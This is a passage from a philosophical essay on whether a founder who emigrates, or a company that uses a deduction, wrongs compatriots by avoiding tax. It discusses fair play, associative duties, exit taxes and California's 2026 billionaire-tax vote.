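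The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed a modern version of this idea in *Law's Empire* (1986). He called the duties that come with belonging to a group, such as a family, a circle of friends or colleagues, "associative obligations". He argued that a group's practices create real obligations only if members can see their duties as special to the group and owed personally by each member to every other. The duties must also express equal concern for every member's well-being. Members of a political community that meets these conditions can have obligations even if they never chose to join it. The founder's duty would then be owed to their fellow citizens.

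Simmons, who is also the best-known critic of consent theories, objects that a practice cannot create a duty just by existing, however strongly people feel bound by it. Members of a criminal gang, for example, may feel intensely loyal to one another. Dworkin can reply that the gang fails his tests. But if a group's demands are binding because it shows equal concern for its members, then the duty seems to rest on justice, and membership only determines to whom we owe it. Harry Beran, another defender of consent, held that adults accept full membership of a state by remaining in it when they come of age. Puryear reports that Simmons raised a related doubt in reply, that ordinary people don't behave as if they had joined anything at that age.

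### Whether one side can end the tie

Even if Dworkin is right that membership creates duties, the founder may still be able to end the membership. An employee who resigns may still owe the firm confidentiality, but owes it no more work. Friends can drift apart without each other's permission, though someone who ends a friendship the day the friend goes into hospital, to avoid visiting, should probably visit anyway. Parents cannot resign while their children are small, so a mother who moves abroad still has to support them.

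Citizenship now looks closer to employment than to parenthood in how easily people can end it. States let their citizens leave and accept one another's former citizens without treating them as deserters. This matters particularly for Dworkin's theory, which derives the content of associative duties largely from a group's own practices, read in their best light. If those practices allow members to leave, leaving does not breach the duties. Even the Laws of Athens, which claimed more authority than a parent has, let a dissatisfied citizen leave with his goods.

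The friend in hospital gives the founder's critics a better comparison. They can say that the founder is leaving just as the relationship is about to become demanding. The comparison has some force, but the cases differ. The friend's illness is a new need, and friendship makes it this person's concern. The decision to sell makes the founder a more promising source of money, but it makes nobody at home needier. If poorer citizens had a claim on that wealth all along, the critics have to show its basis, and the timing of the departure doesn't establish one.

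Critics might also say that our practice, best interpreted, allows people to leave for love or work but not to avoid tax. Public anger at tax exiles is some evidence for this. But the same revenue is lost whatever the motive, and a rule based on motive looks more like a criticism of character than a constraint on leaving. This reply is not conclusive, because motives matter in friendship too.

A founder who moves abroad but keeps their passport is still a member of the state they left. Sharp treats the right to leave a state's territory as distinct from other exit rights, and this founder has used only the right to leave the territory. They therefore still have whatever duties come with membership, which in wartime might include not fighting for the other side. But since most states tax by residence, those duties do not usually include paying tax on a gain made while living abroad.

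### Whether a company can be a member

The company has not left, so it cannot argue that leaving is how one declines an agreement. Locke's account of tacit consent fits the company well: it must obey the country's law for as long as it has property there and enjoys the protection of the courts. Locke compared a resident foreigner to a guest staying with another family. The guest has to follow the rules of the house but does not become a relative, even if he stays all his life.

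Dworkin's sense of membership fits the company badly. A company can make promises through its directors, and it has to keep them. But it cannot vote, it was never a child, and nobody owes it the equal concern that citizens owe one another. Many governments strike companies off the register for failing to file their accounts, without anyone regarding this as exile. The company's directors, staff and shareholders may well be citizens, some of them of other countries. If a director wrongs her compatriots by approving the paper exit, she breaks her own duty, not the company's. One Kantian argument treats a company as a citizen, but it concerns respect for the purpose of tax law.

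By staying, the company has agreed at most to follow that law, which lets it deduct the licence fees. Its critics could argue that agreeing to a law includes agreeing to its purpose. They could also argue that the company may owe something for the benefits it has received, whether or not it agreed to anything, just as a guest who has eaten at a family's table for years may owe something for the food, though he never promised to pay and never became a relative.

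## Fair play and repayment: whether benefits received must be paid for

If the guest who never promised to pay owes something for the food, he owes it because he ate what other people bought and cooked. Under the more general principle of fair play, people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their share in it.

### The principle, and Nozick's loudspeakers

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who benefited. Hart thought people owe this duty to the other cooperating members, even where officials enforce it. So if the founder has broken the principle, the people wronged are other taxpayers.

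John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons 1979) sets out and criticises. Rawls described a just scheme that benefits all its members, requires some sacrifice from each, and works only if nearly all of them cooperate. One member can shirk and still enjoy the benefits as long as the others keep cooperating. Rawls held that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do their part.

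Simmons thinks people can owe a duty of fair play even when a scheme would work without nearly everyone's cooperation. He imagines a neighbourhood that bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. A resident who waters anyway does no damage but still treats the others unfairly. Likewise, if the founder owes a share, they can't justify keeping it on the grounds that the treasury would lose little.

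Nozick rejected the principle altogether. In his best-known example, your neighbours find a public address system and give each adult, including you, one day a year to run it. For 138 days they play records and tell funny stories, and you sometimes open your window to listen. Nozick thought you needn't give up your day when it comes, because you might prefer no broadcasts at all to having them and losing a day. He also denied that a group may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment.

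Simmons replies that these examples concern people who merely receive a benefit, whereas the principle applies to people who accept one. To accept a benefit, someone must either try to get it or take it willingly and knowingly. His example is Jones, who votes against digging a neighbourhood well, refuses to contribute, and then fetches water from it every night. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he is plainly a free rider.

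Many public benefits are harder to classify than well water. We can easily do without some, such as having the police watch the house while we are away. Simmons calls others, such as street patrols, "open" because they reach us whatever we do. On his view, people accept an open benefit only if they think it is worth the burdens that come with it and understand that other people's cooperation produces it. He argues that few citizens think of government in this way, so fair play gives few of them, if any, a duty to obey the state. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, George Klosko starts from the same difficulty, that many people receive the state's main benefits but claim not to want them.

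The founder may have accepted more benefits than most people, for example if the business registered patents, sued a rival in the commercial court and applied for research grants. Like Jones, the founder would then have gone out of their way to get these benefits. But Simmons also remarks that people can avoid open benefits such as the rule of law "only by emigration", and the founder is emigrating.

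### Whether the repayment must take the form of tax

Even people who have accepted benefits may be free to choose how they repay them. Jiafeng Zhu has argued that fair play may require us to give something back, but not to do so by obeying the scheme's rules. In an example that he and Brookes Brown both discuss, John, a runner, uses walkways that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He refuses to help clean but bakes them cakes every week, which they enjoy. John does not seem to be free riding. If he isn't, a citizen who has benefited from the state might repay other citizens without paying this particular tax.

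Brown (2023) compares two cases. Miguel jogs at night in a park that a neighbourhood watch keeps safe, but never takes a turn on patrol. Neda wakes to find that elves have cleared the snow from her drive and left a reasonable bill. Most philosophers blame Miguel and excuse Neda, though neither asked for the benefit. Brown thinks the unfairness lies in being willing to let others work for one's good but unwilling to return the favour. This account would change common views about the duties to vote and pay tax. In *Is Paying Taxes a Moral Duty?*, Brown treats paying tax as a matter of fairness to other taxpayers more than duty to the government.

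In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) answers that people are poor judges of their own contributions. He imagines Dolores, who dislikes driving, so she writes her neighbours a poem instead of taking her turn in the school carpool. She thinks the poem was hard work, but they may disagree. Her neighbours can negotiate with her or leave her out of the carpool, but a country can't negotiate with each citizen or leave some undefended.

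For such necessary goods, Klosko wants a democratic vote to set each person's contribution and everyone to follow the result. His example is Alicia, who is due to begin two years of military service at 18 but would rather make films about the army. If the army needs only half of those eligible, the rest can stay at home, but a lottery should decide who is exempt, and Alicia can't exempt herself. Klosko adds that large public goods need central direction. During the Second World War, the United States built some 300,000 planes under a board with authority over war production, and he finds it hard to imagine the same result if each firm had chosen its own contribution.

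In *Playing Fair and Following the Rules*, Tosi (2016) defends the same conclusion without relying on any danger to the scheme. In his example, someone rides without a ticket in a town whose trains run on an honour system. This passenger enjoys a service that exists because others pay, while claiming a freedom that the others don't have. Tosi thinks people who choose their own form of repayment do the same, since the scheme would collapse if everybody did it. He concludes that they disrespect the other members and violate their rights. A duty of this kind would be a side constraint, though perhaps not an absolute one, because Klosko holds that duties of fair play bind only if other things are equal.

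Klosko and Tosi have the stronger argument about armies and trains. But their answer helps the founder, because if playing fair means following democratically chosen rules, a founder who leaves lawfully has played fair. Critics who think the founder owes more than the rules require need a version of the principle that isn't tied to the rules. Zhu and Brown offer one, but it would let the founder repay in some other way, perhaps by endowing a hospital.

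Brennan, Freiman and Flanigan (2024) go further in *Evading and Aiding* and make a moral case against paying taxes, because one may do better by giving the money elsewhere. But giving elsewhere doesn't repay whatever the founder owes the other taxpayers. John's cakes go to the neighbours who clean the walkways, whereas a gift to famine relief abroad goes to people who never paid for the founder's schooling.

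### People who stop taking the benefits

In 1964, Rawls made the duty of fair play depend on "our having accepted and our intention to continue accepting the benefits". Simmons thought the requirement of intention was irrelevant, and Rawls later dropped it. It still matters a great deal for an emigrant. Rawls was right to drop the requirement, because under it someone who ate at a shared supper and never meant to come back would owe nothing for the meal. But it correctly implied that benefits a person will never take give them no reason to contribute in future.

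Klosko says that citizens must keep contributing to defence because the state has to keep providing it. By his own argument, someone whom the state no longer defends does not have this reason to go on paying. Similarly, a neighbour who has brought a dish to a monthly potluck supper for ten years may stop coming, although it would be unfair to come and eat without bringing one.

Tosi's test gives a similar result. A free rider relies on other people to keep up a scheme while refusing to do so himself. Emigrants who give up the benefits when they stop paying don't rely on anyone to stay. If everybody left, the scheme would end, but the emigrants would no longer be relying on it.

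It is harder to say what someone owes if they leave just before their turn. Suppose you love the loudspeaker broadcasts and request songs, but you move away on the evening of day 138, before you have done any work. You have accepted 138 days of other people's efforts, and moving doesn't cancel what you owe for them. Simmons thinks a fair share of the work is proportional to the benefits received. The share for a full year is one day, so you owe a little over a third of a day. Your neighbours could reasonably ask you to run the system for an evening before you leave, but not for a day every year for the rest of your life.

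Critics can say the founder is in your position. Other people paid tax on their wages every year, while the founder's shares grew in value untaxed for perhaps twenty years because the state would tax the gain only when they were sold. This is the best fair-play argument against the founder, and it helps explain why some states charge exit taxes.

How good the comparison is depends on whether the state was postponing a payment or only taxing sales. If the state taxes gains when owners sell their shares, give them away or die, and has merely overlooked emigration, the untaxed gain looks like an unpaid bill that the founder is leaving behind. If the state forgives the gains of owners who die without selling, plenty of people who never emigrate escape the tax too. The tax then seems more like a charge on selling than a delayed payment for twenty years of public services. Unlike you, the founder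 has also already contributed something, by paying tax on a salary and on everything they bought.

### The founder who comes back for half the year

Now suppose the founder moves their legal residence but spends 170 days a year in the old country, just under the limit at which it would tax them as a resident. They also keep its passport in case of war or serious illness. Both arrangements are lawful, but this founder still takes the benefits. They count on other people to stay and pay for the police and the hospitals while giving little in return, which is the unfairness Brown describes.

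Simmons argues that spending time in a place isn't enough to create the duty. He describes a salesman who works all day in a pretty neighbourhood and enjoys it as much as the residents do. Nobody thinks he has to help with the gardening, even if the council makes him an honorary member. But besides enjoying clean streets, the part-year founder applies to renew their passport and may book an appointment at a public hospital. The passport is useful even in years when nothing goes wrong, just as fire insurance is useful to people who pay premiums but whose houses never burn down.

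A fair premium would be much smaller than the tax on a 100 million gain. If public services cost 20,000 a year for each resident, 170 days of services cost about 9,300. The founder might owe that much for each year the arrangement lasted, plus something for the passport's protection, minus the sales tax they pay while visiting. A founder who had left for good and given up the passport would owe nothing for those years.

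The company, which never left, is more open to a fair-play objection than either version of the founder. A smaller rival that can't afford a foreign patent subsidiary pays full tax for the same roads and courts. Because the law allows the company to deduct its licence fees, the rival has no complaint under Klosko's version of fair play, unless the company is free riding on other firms' good-faith reading of the law. Under Brown's version, the rival does have a complaint, and the company can answer it only by showing that it gives back something proportionate in another way. Wages count for little here, since the company already gets work in exchange for them.

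The plant's owner no longer uses the near bank's roads or fire brigade for the factory, so the near bank has little claim to future payments on grounds of fair play. Its residents have a much stronger complaint about the smoke.

### How much the founder would have to repay

Suppose the home state taxes gains at 25 per cent, so the founder's departure costs it 25 million. Suppose also that the state spent 300,000 on the founder, counting schooling and everything else it can identify. If the founder owes all of that and has repaid none of it, the debt is 1.2 per cent of the lost tax. Any claim to the remaining 24.7 million needs a justification other than repayment.

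Sam makes a more ambitious case for repayment. He argues that states educate their citizens partly to help them lead independent lives and partly to raise the country's productivity, and that they expect a fair return on the investment. Where a state has no actual contract with its citizens, he suggests two other grounds for repayment, hypothetical contract and restitution. Under a hypothetical contract, people may owe what they would have agreed to if someone could have asked them. Under restitution, someone who benefits at another's expense should compensate them, unless the benefit was a gift.

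Adding a return increases the debt but leaves it far below the lost tax. If the state spent the 300,000 an average of thirty years ago and deserves 5 per cent a year, the founder owes about 1.3 million, which is about 5 per cent of the 25 million in lost tax. To recover the full amount, the state would need a return of nearly 16 per cent a year for thirty years. Sam himself allows that restitution may support compensation but not a return.

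The founder may also have repaid the money before leaving. If they paid 40,000 a year more in tax than their public services cost, they repaid the 300,000 in less than eight years. Sam describes emigrants as paying until the state has received just compensation, so a claim based on repayment must eventually end.

If repayment follows cost, a nurse who emigrates after attending the same school and costing the state the same 300,000 owes as much as the founder does. Few people who are angry at tax exiles would want to send her that bill. Sam mentions that fair compensation could depend on income and ability to pay instead, which would make the founder's bill much larger than hers. But the difference would then be unrelated to what either of them received.

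A defender of the larger bill could appeal to hypothetical contract. Before anyone knew which pupils would get rich, the whole class might have agreed that the successful ones would pay more. But even if they would have agreed, that doesn't bind them now. If I would have sold you my bicycle for 100 last week, but you never asked, you can't claim it at that price today. The pupils' imagined agreement is attractive because it seems a fair way to share unequal fortunes, which is an argument about justice and not about paying for what one received.

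### Whether public institutions made the fortune

The figure of 300,000 leaves out a lot. Without courts, patents, a stable currency and a workforce that could read, the founder would have had no business to sell. Klosko says almost any arrangement is better than Hobbes's state of nature, a life without government. Someone might therefore measure the founder's debt by what these institutions were worth to the founder rather than by their cost, and that could be most of the 100 million.

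We don't usually measure a debt by how much the benefit is worth to the person who received it. A surgeon who saves my life gives me something worth more than everything I own, but I owe her only her fee. Many other people were also necessary to the founder's success, including the early employees, the investor who put in the first 50,000, and the parents who lent their garage. If being necessary entitled each of them to the full value of what followed, the founder would owe the same 100 million several times over. Klosko uses the value of a benefit mainly to set an upper limit on what people owe, since it is unfair to ask them to pay more for a scheme than they get from it.

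The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel make the deeper argument that property is a legal convention defined partly by tax rules. On their view, whether the founder is entitled to 100 million or 75 million depends on whether the whole system of property and tax is just. They deny that the founder already owned the full 100 million before the state claimed a quarter of it.

If Murphy and Nagel are right, the founder can't defend leaving just by saying "it's my money". But their argument doesn't support a claim for repayment either. Repaying someone means giving them something of ours in return for what they gave us, and Murphy and Nagel think we can't tell what is ours until we know which system is just. The laws that define the founder's property include one that lets emigrants sell shares abroad without paying tax at home. A critic who says the founder isn't entitled to the proceeds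 has to argue that this law is unjust.

Supporters of redistributive taxes mostly appeal to justice. Cowen (2023), in *Neoliberal Social Justice and Taxation*, reports that liberal egalitarians defend taxation as a way to achieve distributive justice, political equality and a stable regime. None of these aims depends on what the founder's education cost. If the founder had left school at sixteen and cost the state half as much, the tax on the gain would still be 25 million.

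## Duties of justice to the compatriots one leaves

Bertram asks whether a rich person can end a duty of justice to poorer compatriots by leaving the country. Suppose the founder owes something to the worst-off at home because they all live under the same institutions, but then moves abroad and perhaps changes nationality. Sidgwick could find no principle to limit such a departure, and Bertram admits that the question still puzzles him.

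The founder also acquires new compatriots, some of them poor. Bertram points out that a tax exile may do a great deal for the worst-off in the new country and so fulfil new duties there, though the exile shopped around for duties that cost less. If the founder pays 5 million on the sale abroad instead of 25 million at home, the new country gains 5 million and the old one loses 25 million. If the founder already owed the 25 million at home, paying 5 million abroad does not settle that debt, even if the money might do more good on a poor island.

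Bertram considers the view that the tax exile acts wrongly but that forcing them to behave better would also be wrong. Bertram finds this view incomplete, since it doesn't specify what the exile has failed to do.

A commenter on his post imagined three doctors, all trained at public expense. One emigrates for higher pay, one stays home and becomes a poet, and one follows a lover abroad. The country loses a doctor each time. If the doctors had a duty to be useful, the poet broke it as much as the emigrants did, which few people would accept. A duty to contribute a share of whatever one has is more plausible. The poet meets it by paying tax on a small income, while the emigrants may stop meeting it, whatever their reasons for leaving.

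### Duties that nobody chose

The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks a duty of justice to compatriots can continue after a person leaves the country. According to Bertram, she bases it on what people owe one another as fellow members of a scheme of justice. As Sam reports her argument, these are natural duties, which people have without promising anything or choosing to accept any benefit. Being born into a country with the right sort of institutions may be enough to give someone these duties.

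Stilz imagines a case, Elite Escape, in which all the world's rich people move to an unclaimed island and found their own state. If the right to leave were unconditional, they could abandon everyone else and owe them nothing further. Stilz finds this absurd and concludes that a state may keep taxing its emigrants, although it generally may not stop them from leaving.

Elite Escape would be a disaster for the people left behind, but a disaster that many people cause together doesn't prove that each of them did wrong. A surgeon who retires at fifty wrongs nobody, even though patients would die if every surgeon in the country did the same. To blame an individual emigrant, Stilz needs her other premise, that each rich person already owed a share.

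The economist John Quiggin questioned that premise in the comments on Bertram's post. He thought that most migrants are young adults, and that it is odd to call them members of a scheme they left at the earliest opportunity. He added that this makes the case against tax exiles stronger. The founder lived under the home country's institutions for decades and the whole gain of 100 million built up in that time, while a nineteen-year-old who leaves with few possessions has no such gain. Membership therefore seems a better basis for a claim on wealth that people built up as members than for a claim on what they earn later.

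The right to emigrate doesn't obviously defeat such a claim. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, argues that leaving a state's territory need not dissolve one's obligations to it. He thinks people have this right because it protects their basic rights, serves their freedom, and helps them escape unequal relations with their rulers. A founder who moves and pays the 25 million still gets all three benefits.

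### The comparison with secession

Sam defends a similar conclusion by comparing emigrants with regions that secede. The philosopher Allen Buchanan called it the Secession of the Haves when the richest province of a country votes for independence solely to stop paying for the poorer ones. He objected that this lets a group "convert fellow citizens into strangers" whenever it likes, and so reduce what it owes them. In his view, the rich province may secede only if it keeps some of its duties to the rest and compensates them for having relied on its membership. He made an exception for a province that the others had been exploiting.

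Philosophers disagree about when secession is justified. Some allow it only as a remedy for grave injustice, some allow it so that a people can govern itself, and some require only a majority vote in the region. Sam observes that even this last group forbids secession that would do a clear injustice to those left behind. So almost nobody defends a region's right to secede from a decent state just to save tax. Sam thinks this is inconsistent with defending a person's right to emigrate for the same reason, as almost everybody does.

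Sam contrasts leaving a jurisdiction with making a promise. When I promise you something, I give you a new right and myself a new duty. If leaving cancels a duty of justice, the person who leaves takes something away from other people by their own decision alone. Philosophers usually attach conditions to powers like that. Locke thought people could acquire unowned land by working on it, which obliges everyone else to keep off, but only if they left "enough and as good" for others. Sam wants a comparable condition on leaving. He concedes that the argument works only if duties of justice don't depend on consent. If they do, an emigrant who stops consenting has no duty left to cancel.

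Unlike an emigrant, a seceding province takes land with it, and also residents who voted to stay. Sam doesn't think this difference defeats the comparison between emigration and secession. But he accepts that emigrants often want to join people abroad, while secessionists mainly want to be rid of people, and he thinks this justifies a somewhat wider right to emigrate than to secede.

The losses also differ in size. Losing its richest province could cripple a state, but losing the founder's 25 million would barely affect a large treasury. A small loss doesn't excuse someone from paying a share they owe, just as it doesn't excuse the neighbour who waters the lawn during a ban. But because the founder's departure causes so small a loss, the comparison mostly supports rules for emigrants as a class. It doesn't establish that the founder owed a share in the first place.

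### Brock and Blake on skilled emigrants

Much of the debate about leaving concerns doctors and engineers from poor countries. Sam cites estimates by Devesh Kapur and John McHale that the emigration rate of skilled people is above 80 per cent in Grenada, Jamaica and Haiti, and 47 per cent in Ghana. These countries lose medical care, tax revenue and future leaders. They also gain, because emigrants send money home, some return with new skills, and the hope of emigrating leads more people to train. Sam reads the research as suggesting that the poorest countries usually lose more than they gain.

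Gillian Brock and Michael Blake took opposite sides in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). As Sam reports them, Brock argued that a poor but legitimate state may sometimes tax skilled emigrants or moderately restrict their departure, because the needs of the world's worst-off people are so pressing. Blake argued that restrictions would make would-be emigrants bear an unfair share of the burden of putting things right. A nurse made to stay in Ghana might give up most of what she could have earned in her life, while an accountant in the same town and rich people abroad give up nothing.

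Blake also defended leaving as part of people's freedom to form relationships with whomever they choose. Sharp objects that refusing people entry damages their relationships just as much, so this freedom can't explain what is distinctive about a right to leave. In *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, Oberman (2016) reaches a conclusion close to Blake's for a different reason. He argues that the facts about brain drain are too uncertain to make a compelling case for restricting emigration.

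Blake's point about unfair burdens is a much stronger defense of the nurse than of the founder, because an exit tax of 25 million is exactly what a resident would pay on selling the same shares. But Brock's argument is also hard to apply to the founder. If the founder is leaving a rich country, its worst-off citizens are rarely in the position of patients in a clinic with no nurse.

### Tax first, and restriction only as a last resort

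Sam sets out ten conditions a state must meet when it taxes or restricts emigrants. The state may act only if departures cause it or the wider world a great loss, and only if that loss is a serious injustice. It must also be a legitimate state in good standing and not threaten the emigrants' other human rights.

If a state meets these conditions, it must begin with a tax. It may restrict movement only if it can't collect the tax, if the tax can't cover the loss, or if taxing would treat the destination country unfairly. Any restriction must be the mildest that works. Sam also says the state should turn first to people who leave to avoid tax, then to those who leave for other economic reasons, and to richer people before poorer ones. It may turn to people who leave for political, cultural or personal reasons only in an emergency, after exhausting the other possibilities.

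Officials can investigate motives, as Sam points out, and already do so for conscientious objectors and for foreigners who marry citizens. Motive is a sensible test for deciding whose movement to restrict but a worse one for deciding who should pay. If the founder owes poorer compatriots part of the gain, leaving to be with a partner abroad doesn't reduce the amount.

Sam keeps restrictions on emigration as a fallback because a state can't easily tax people who have left. It doesn't know what they earn and can't punish them for lying about it. The Philippines tried to tax its citizens abroad and largely failed. The destination country could help, but it has little reason to unless the home state can threaten to stop its people from leaving.

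Sam gives an example in which skilled workers would still emigrate if they paid up to 35 per cent of their income in tax, and their home state wants 20 per cent. The destination could collect that 20 per cent for the home state and still take up to 15 per cent for itself, whereas it would get nothing if the workers never arrived. Sam therefore expects the destination to cooperate, and the home state would then rarely need to restrict emigration.

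This may well work, but only if the home state would sometimes carry out the threat. If confining a nurse would wrong her, threatening to confine her in order to bargain with a foreign treasury is also hard to justify. Sam thinks restrictions don't wrong her when his conditions hold, but Blake would disagree.

### What three taxes would take from the founder

A 25 per cent exit tax treats the founder's shares as sold on departure and takes 25 million. The state can collect the money before the founder goes, or take security for it, so it needs no help from abroad. But the founder hasn't sold anything and may not have the cash. If the shares later fall and the real gain is only 50 million, the founder will have paid twice the tax due on a sale. The new country may also charge its own tax of 5 million on the eventual sale.

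A trailing tax continues for some years after departure. Suppose it lasts ten years, at the same 25 per cent rate, and gives credit for foreign tax. A founder who sells in the third year pays 5 million abroad and 20 million at home, while one who waits until the eleventh year pays only 5 million abroad.

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a related tax in the 1970s, mainly for skilled people who leave poor countries. A Bhagwati tax is a trailing tax on emigrants' worldwide earnings for a period after they leave, such as ten years. At 20 per cent, a doctor who earns 150,000 a year abroad would pay 30,000 a year to the country she left. She would have owed no exit tax because she owned no shares. The founder would owe 4 million over ten years if he or she started a new career at 2 million a year.

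Bertram noted that a charge on wealth at the border doesn't cover future earnings, and he wondered whether we should deplore emigrants who put those earnings out of reach. A Bhagwati tax would cover those earnings. But the founder will earn the 2 million a year among new colleagues, under new institutions and with new poor neighbours, so the old compatriots have a weaker claim to it than to the 100 million. Of the three taxes, an exit tax best fits the duty of justice in the founder's case, because it covers only the gain made during membership.

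### The case for the untaxed pensioner

*Must Everybody Pay Tax Somewhere?* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, argues that individuals have no moral duty to pay a substantial tax in any state. Its main example is a Dutch citizen who went to school and university in the Netherlands and left thirty years ago. He worked for an international organisation in the United States and then in several developing countries, and has retired to Portugal to grow wine grapes.

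No country taxes his pension. He neither lives in the Netherlands nor earns anything there. A treaty between the United States and Portugal gives Portugal the right to tax pensions, and Portugal exempts newcomers' foreign income to attract them. (Portugal introduced a 10 per cent tax on such pensions in 2020 and decided in late 2023 to phase out the scheme.) He still pays some tax when he buys things, but at flat rates that do not depend on how rich he is.

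The chapter considers whether he does wrong under two views of justice. On a cosmopolitan view, he owes a share to people everywhere. But no world treasury exists to collect it, and paying more tax to Germany or the United States mostly benefits people who are already well off by world standards. A poor German may live better than a fairly rich person in Chad. Even money meant for the world's poor has to pass through two governments, and either may spend it on something else. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar has proposed a levy on citizenship of rich countries to benefit people born in poor ones, but the chapter argues that nobody can owe a tax that doesn't exist yet. It accepts that rich people may have a humanitarian duty to give to those in greatest need.

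This gives a cosmopolitan good reason not to mind which treasury the founder pays, but it doesn't entitle the founder to keep the money. If the founder owes a share to people everywhere, moving doesn't cancel that debt, and they could pay it by donating to a malaria clinic, for example.

On a statist view, duties of social justice exist only among members of the same state. The law sets how much members must pay, and they owe no more. The chapter adds that a person's choice of community is morally neutral. The pensioner was not yet a member of the Portuguese state when he accepted its offer, so no bond with its taxpayers could require him to refuse. An elected parliament had made the offer because it expected the country to gain from people like him. His Portuguese neighbours may dislike the policy, but they have little reason to complain about him.

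The chapter's case is harder to make for the country a person leaves, because the person is already a member there. Its first reply is that the right to leave expresses personal freedom, so leaving is fully justified. But a right not to be stopped from leaving does not by itself show that leaving is not wrong. The better reply is that states can charge people for leaving through an exit tax, a trailing tax or a tax on skilled emigrants. If a state imposes none of these, the chapter argues, its voters have shown that they value mobility more than the revenue, and the emigrant need not make up for their decision.

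The pensioner is an easier case than the founder because he earned his pension abroad after leaving, so the Netherlands never had an untaxed gain to lose. The chapter excludes companies because its question is about human beings who live and consume somewhere. The company has no personal freedom to express by leaving, and it hasn't left. It could use only the argument about the state's choice, by pointing out that the home state lets it deduct the licence fees.

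### Whether a state's silence releases the person who leaves

A state that doesn't tax emigrants hasn't necessarily released them from any duties of justice they owe their compatriots, just as a creditor who doesn't sue hasn't necessarily forgiven the debt. Whether it has released them depends on why it doesn't tax them.

Suppose parliament debated an exit tax and rejected it because it would discourage people from starting businesses at home and so leave poorer citizens worse off. The founder can fairly rely on that decision. The founder owes the duty to poorer compatriots, but parliament acts for them, much as a guardian may give up a child's claim when doing so benefits the child. A guardian who gives up the claim as a favour to a friend doesn't release the friend in the same way. The same goes for a parliament that dropped the tax to please its donors.

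A state might leave emigrants untaxed because its parliament never considered them, or because, like the Philippines, it wanted the tax but couldn't collect it. In either case, its voters have not shown that they prefer mobility to revenue, so the founder can't treat the state's inability to collect the tax as a decision to forgo it.

Treaties and European law are harder to classify. EU law limits how far member states may use taxes to hinder moves within the Union. The chapter treats this as a joint decision by the member states to put their internal market first. Yet a Dutch majority that wanted a heavier tax on people moving to Portugal today couldn't simply enact one, so we can infer little about what Dutch voters now want from the absence of such a tax. But the Dutch gain from the arrangement, because they can work, trade and retire across the Union on the same terms. It is reasonable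 to hold them to a bargain that benefits them, as we hold people to a constitution they didn't write.

That defence is weaker when a poor country had little power to shape the rules that bind it. Sam argues that rich states have a tremendous advantage in negotiating international law. If Jamaica can't tax its emigrant doctors because richer countries won't help collect the money, then Jamaicans haven't chosen to forgo the tax.

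Even when nobody has released the founder from the duty, someone has to determine how much they owe. For most emigrants, only a law can settle the amount. The founder's case is clearer, because the home state already charges residents 25 per cent when they sell their shares. But the founder can reply that residents owe no more than the law demands, even when the law is too lenient. If a neighbour's heirs escape tax on similar shares through a gap in the rules, few of us think they must pay it anyway.

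This reply is strong against anyone who thinks institutions alone settle each person's share, but it doesn't rule out every duty. According to the chapter, the tax scholar Ilan Benshalom holds that individuals have a duty to help establish just institutions at home. A founder with that duty shouldn't lobby against a fair exit tax and then cite its absence as an excuse. They may also have a serious reason to give some of the gain to people who would have benefited from the tax. But where no law fixes a sum, that reason is hard to turn into a side constraint against keeping any particular part of the 25 million.

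If a duty survives, it is a duty to pay, which people can meet and still leave. A founder who leaves purely to save tax, but pays an exit tax set at a fair rate, has given poorer compatriots the share of the gain that justice required.

### California's vote on billionaires

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a tax on people who could leave the state. A healthcare workers' union had put it on the ballot. According to Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires*, it would have imposed a one-off 5 per cent tax on the net assets of residents worth more than $1 billion at the end of the year. Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* puts the number affected at about 250. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion over five years, mostly to replace federal money that Congress had cut from healthcare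 for people on low incomes.

Some billionaires left before the vote. According to a Stanford University study reported by CBS News, those who left, including Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, had taken about $540 billion out of the tax's reach, or 30 per cent of the wealth of California's billionaires. The study also concluded that the tax might raise only about $30 billion, which is $70 billion less than the other estimate. The departures can't account for all of that shortfall, since a 5 per cent tax on $540 billion would raise $27 billion.

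Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Brin had given $102 million to a committee he founded to oppose it, while supporters raised $33.5 million. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* adds that voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo that ban. The union says it will try again in 2028 if lawmakers don't find the money for healthcare.

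California's vote against the wealth tax is an unusually clear example of a state choosing not to tax. On the chapter's view, the billionaires who left have no reason to feel guilty about avoiding a wealth tax, and those who stayed won't pay one either. Critics can answer that the choice wasn't free. Business leaders had threatened to leave if the measure passed, and Governor Gavin Newsom argued against it partly because he expected rich residents to go. If the billionaires did owe poorer Californians this money, they can't claim the vote released them, because fear of their departure helped decide it.

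It is unclear how much that fear mattered. Newsom also objected that the tax would fund healthcare but not the state's other needs, and the largest teachers' union opposed it. WFTV reports that the same voters indefinitely extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, so they were willing to tax rich people who might leave. The result is decent evidence of what Californians wanted, but it doesn't prove that justice required nothing more.

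The departures may still reduce California's income tax revenue, which depends heavily on its richest residents. But a billionaire who moves to another state keeps the same national compatriots and still pays federal tax. Sam notes that a federal government can use that tax to move money from states that gain rich residents to states that lose them. In this case, though, the federal government had cut the healthcare money. Newsom wanted a national tax on billionaires instead. Nobody could avoid that tax by moving to another state, and a billionaire who gave up American citizenship to avoid it would probably have to pay the exit tax first.

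## Whether one must respect the purpose of a rule as well as its wording

The company has answered most of the complaints against it by pointing out that the home state lets it deduct its licence fees. Its critics reply that parliament allowed the deduction for a different purpose, and that a company should do more than obey the wording of a tax law.

### What the company saves

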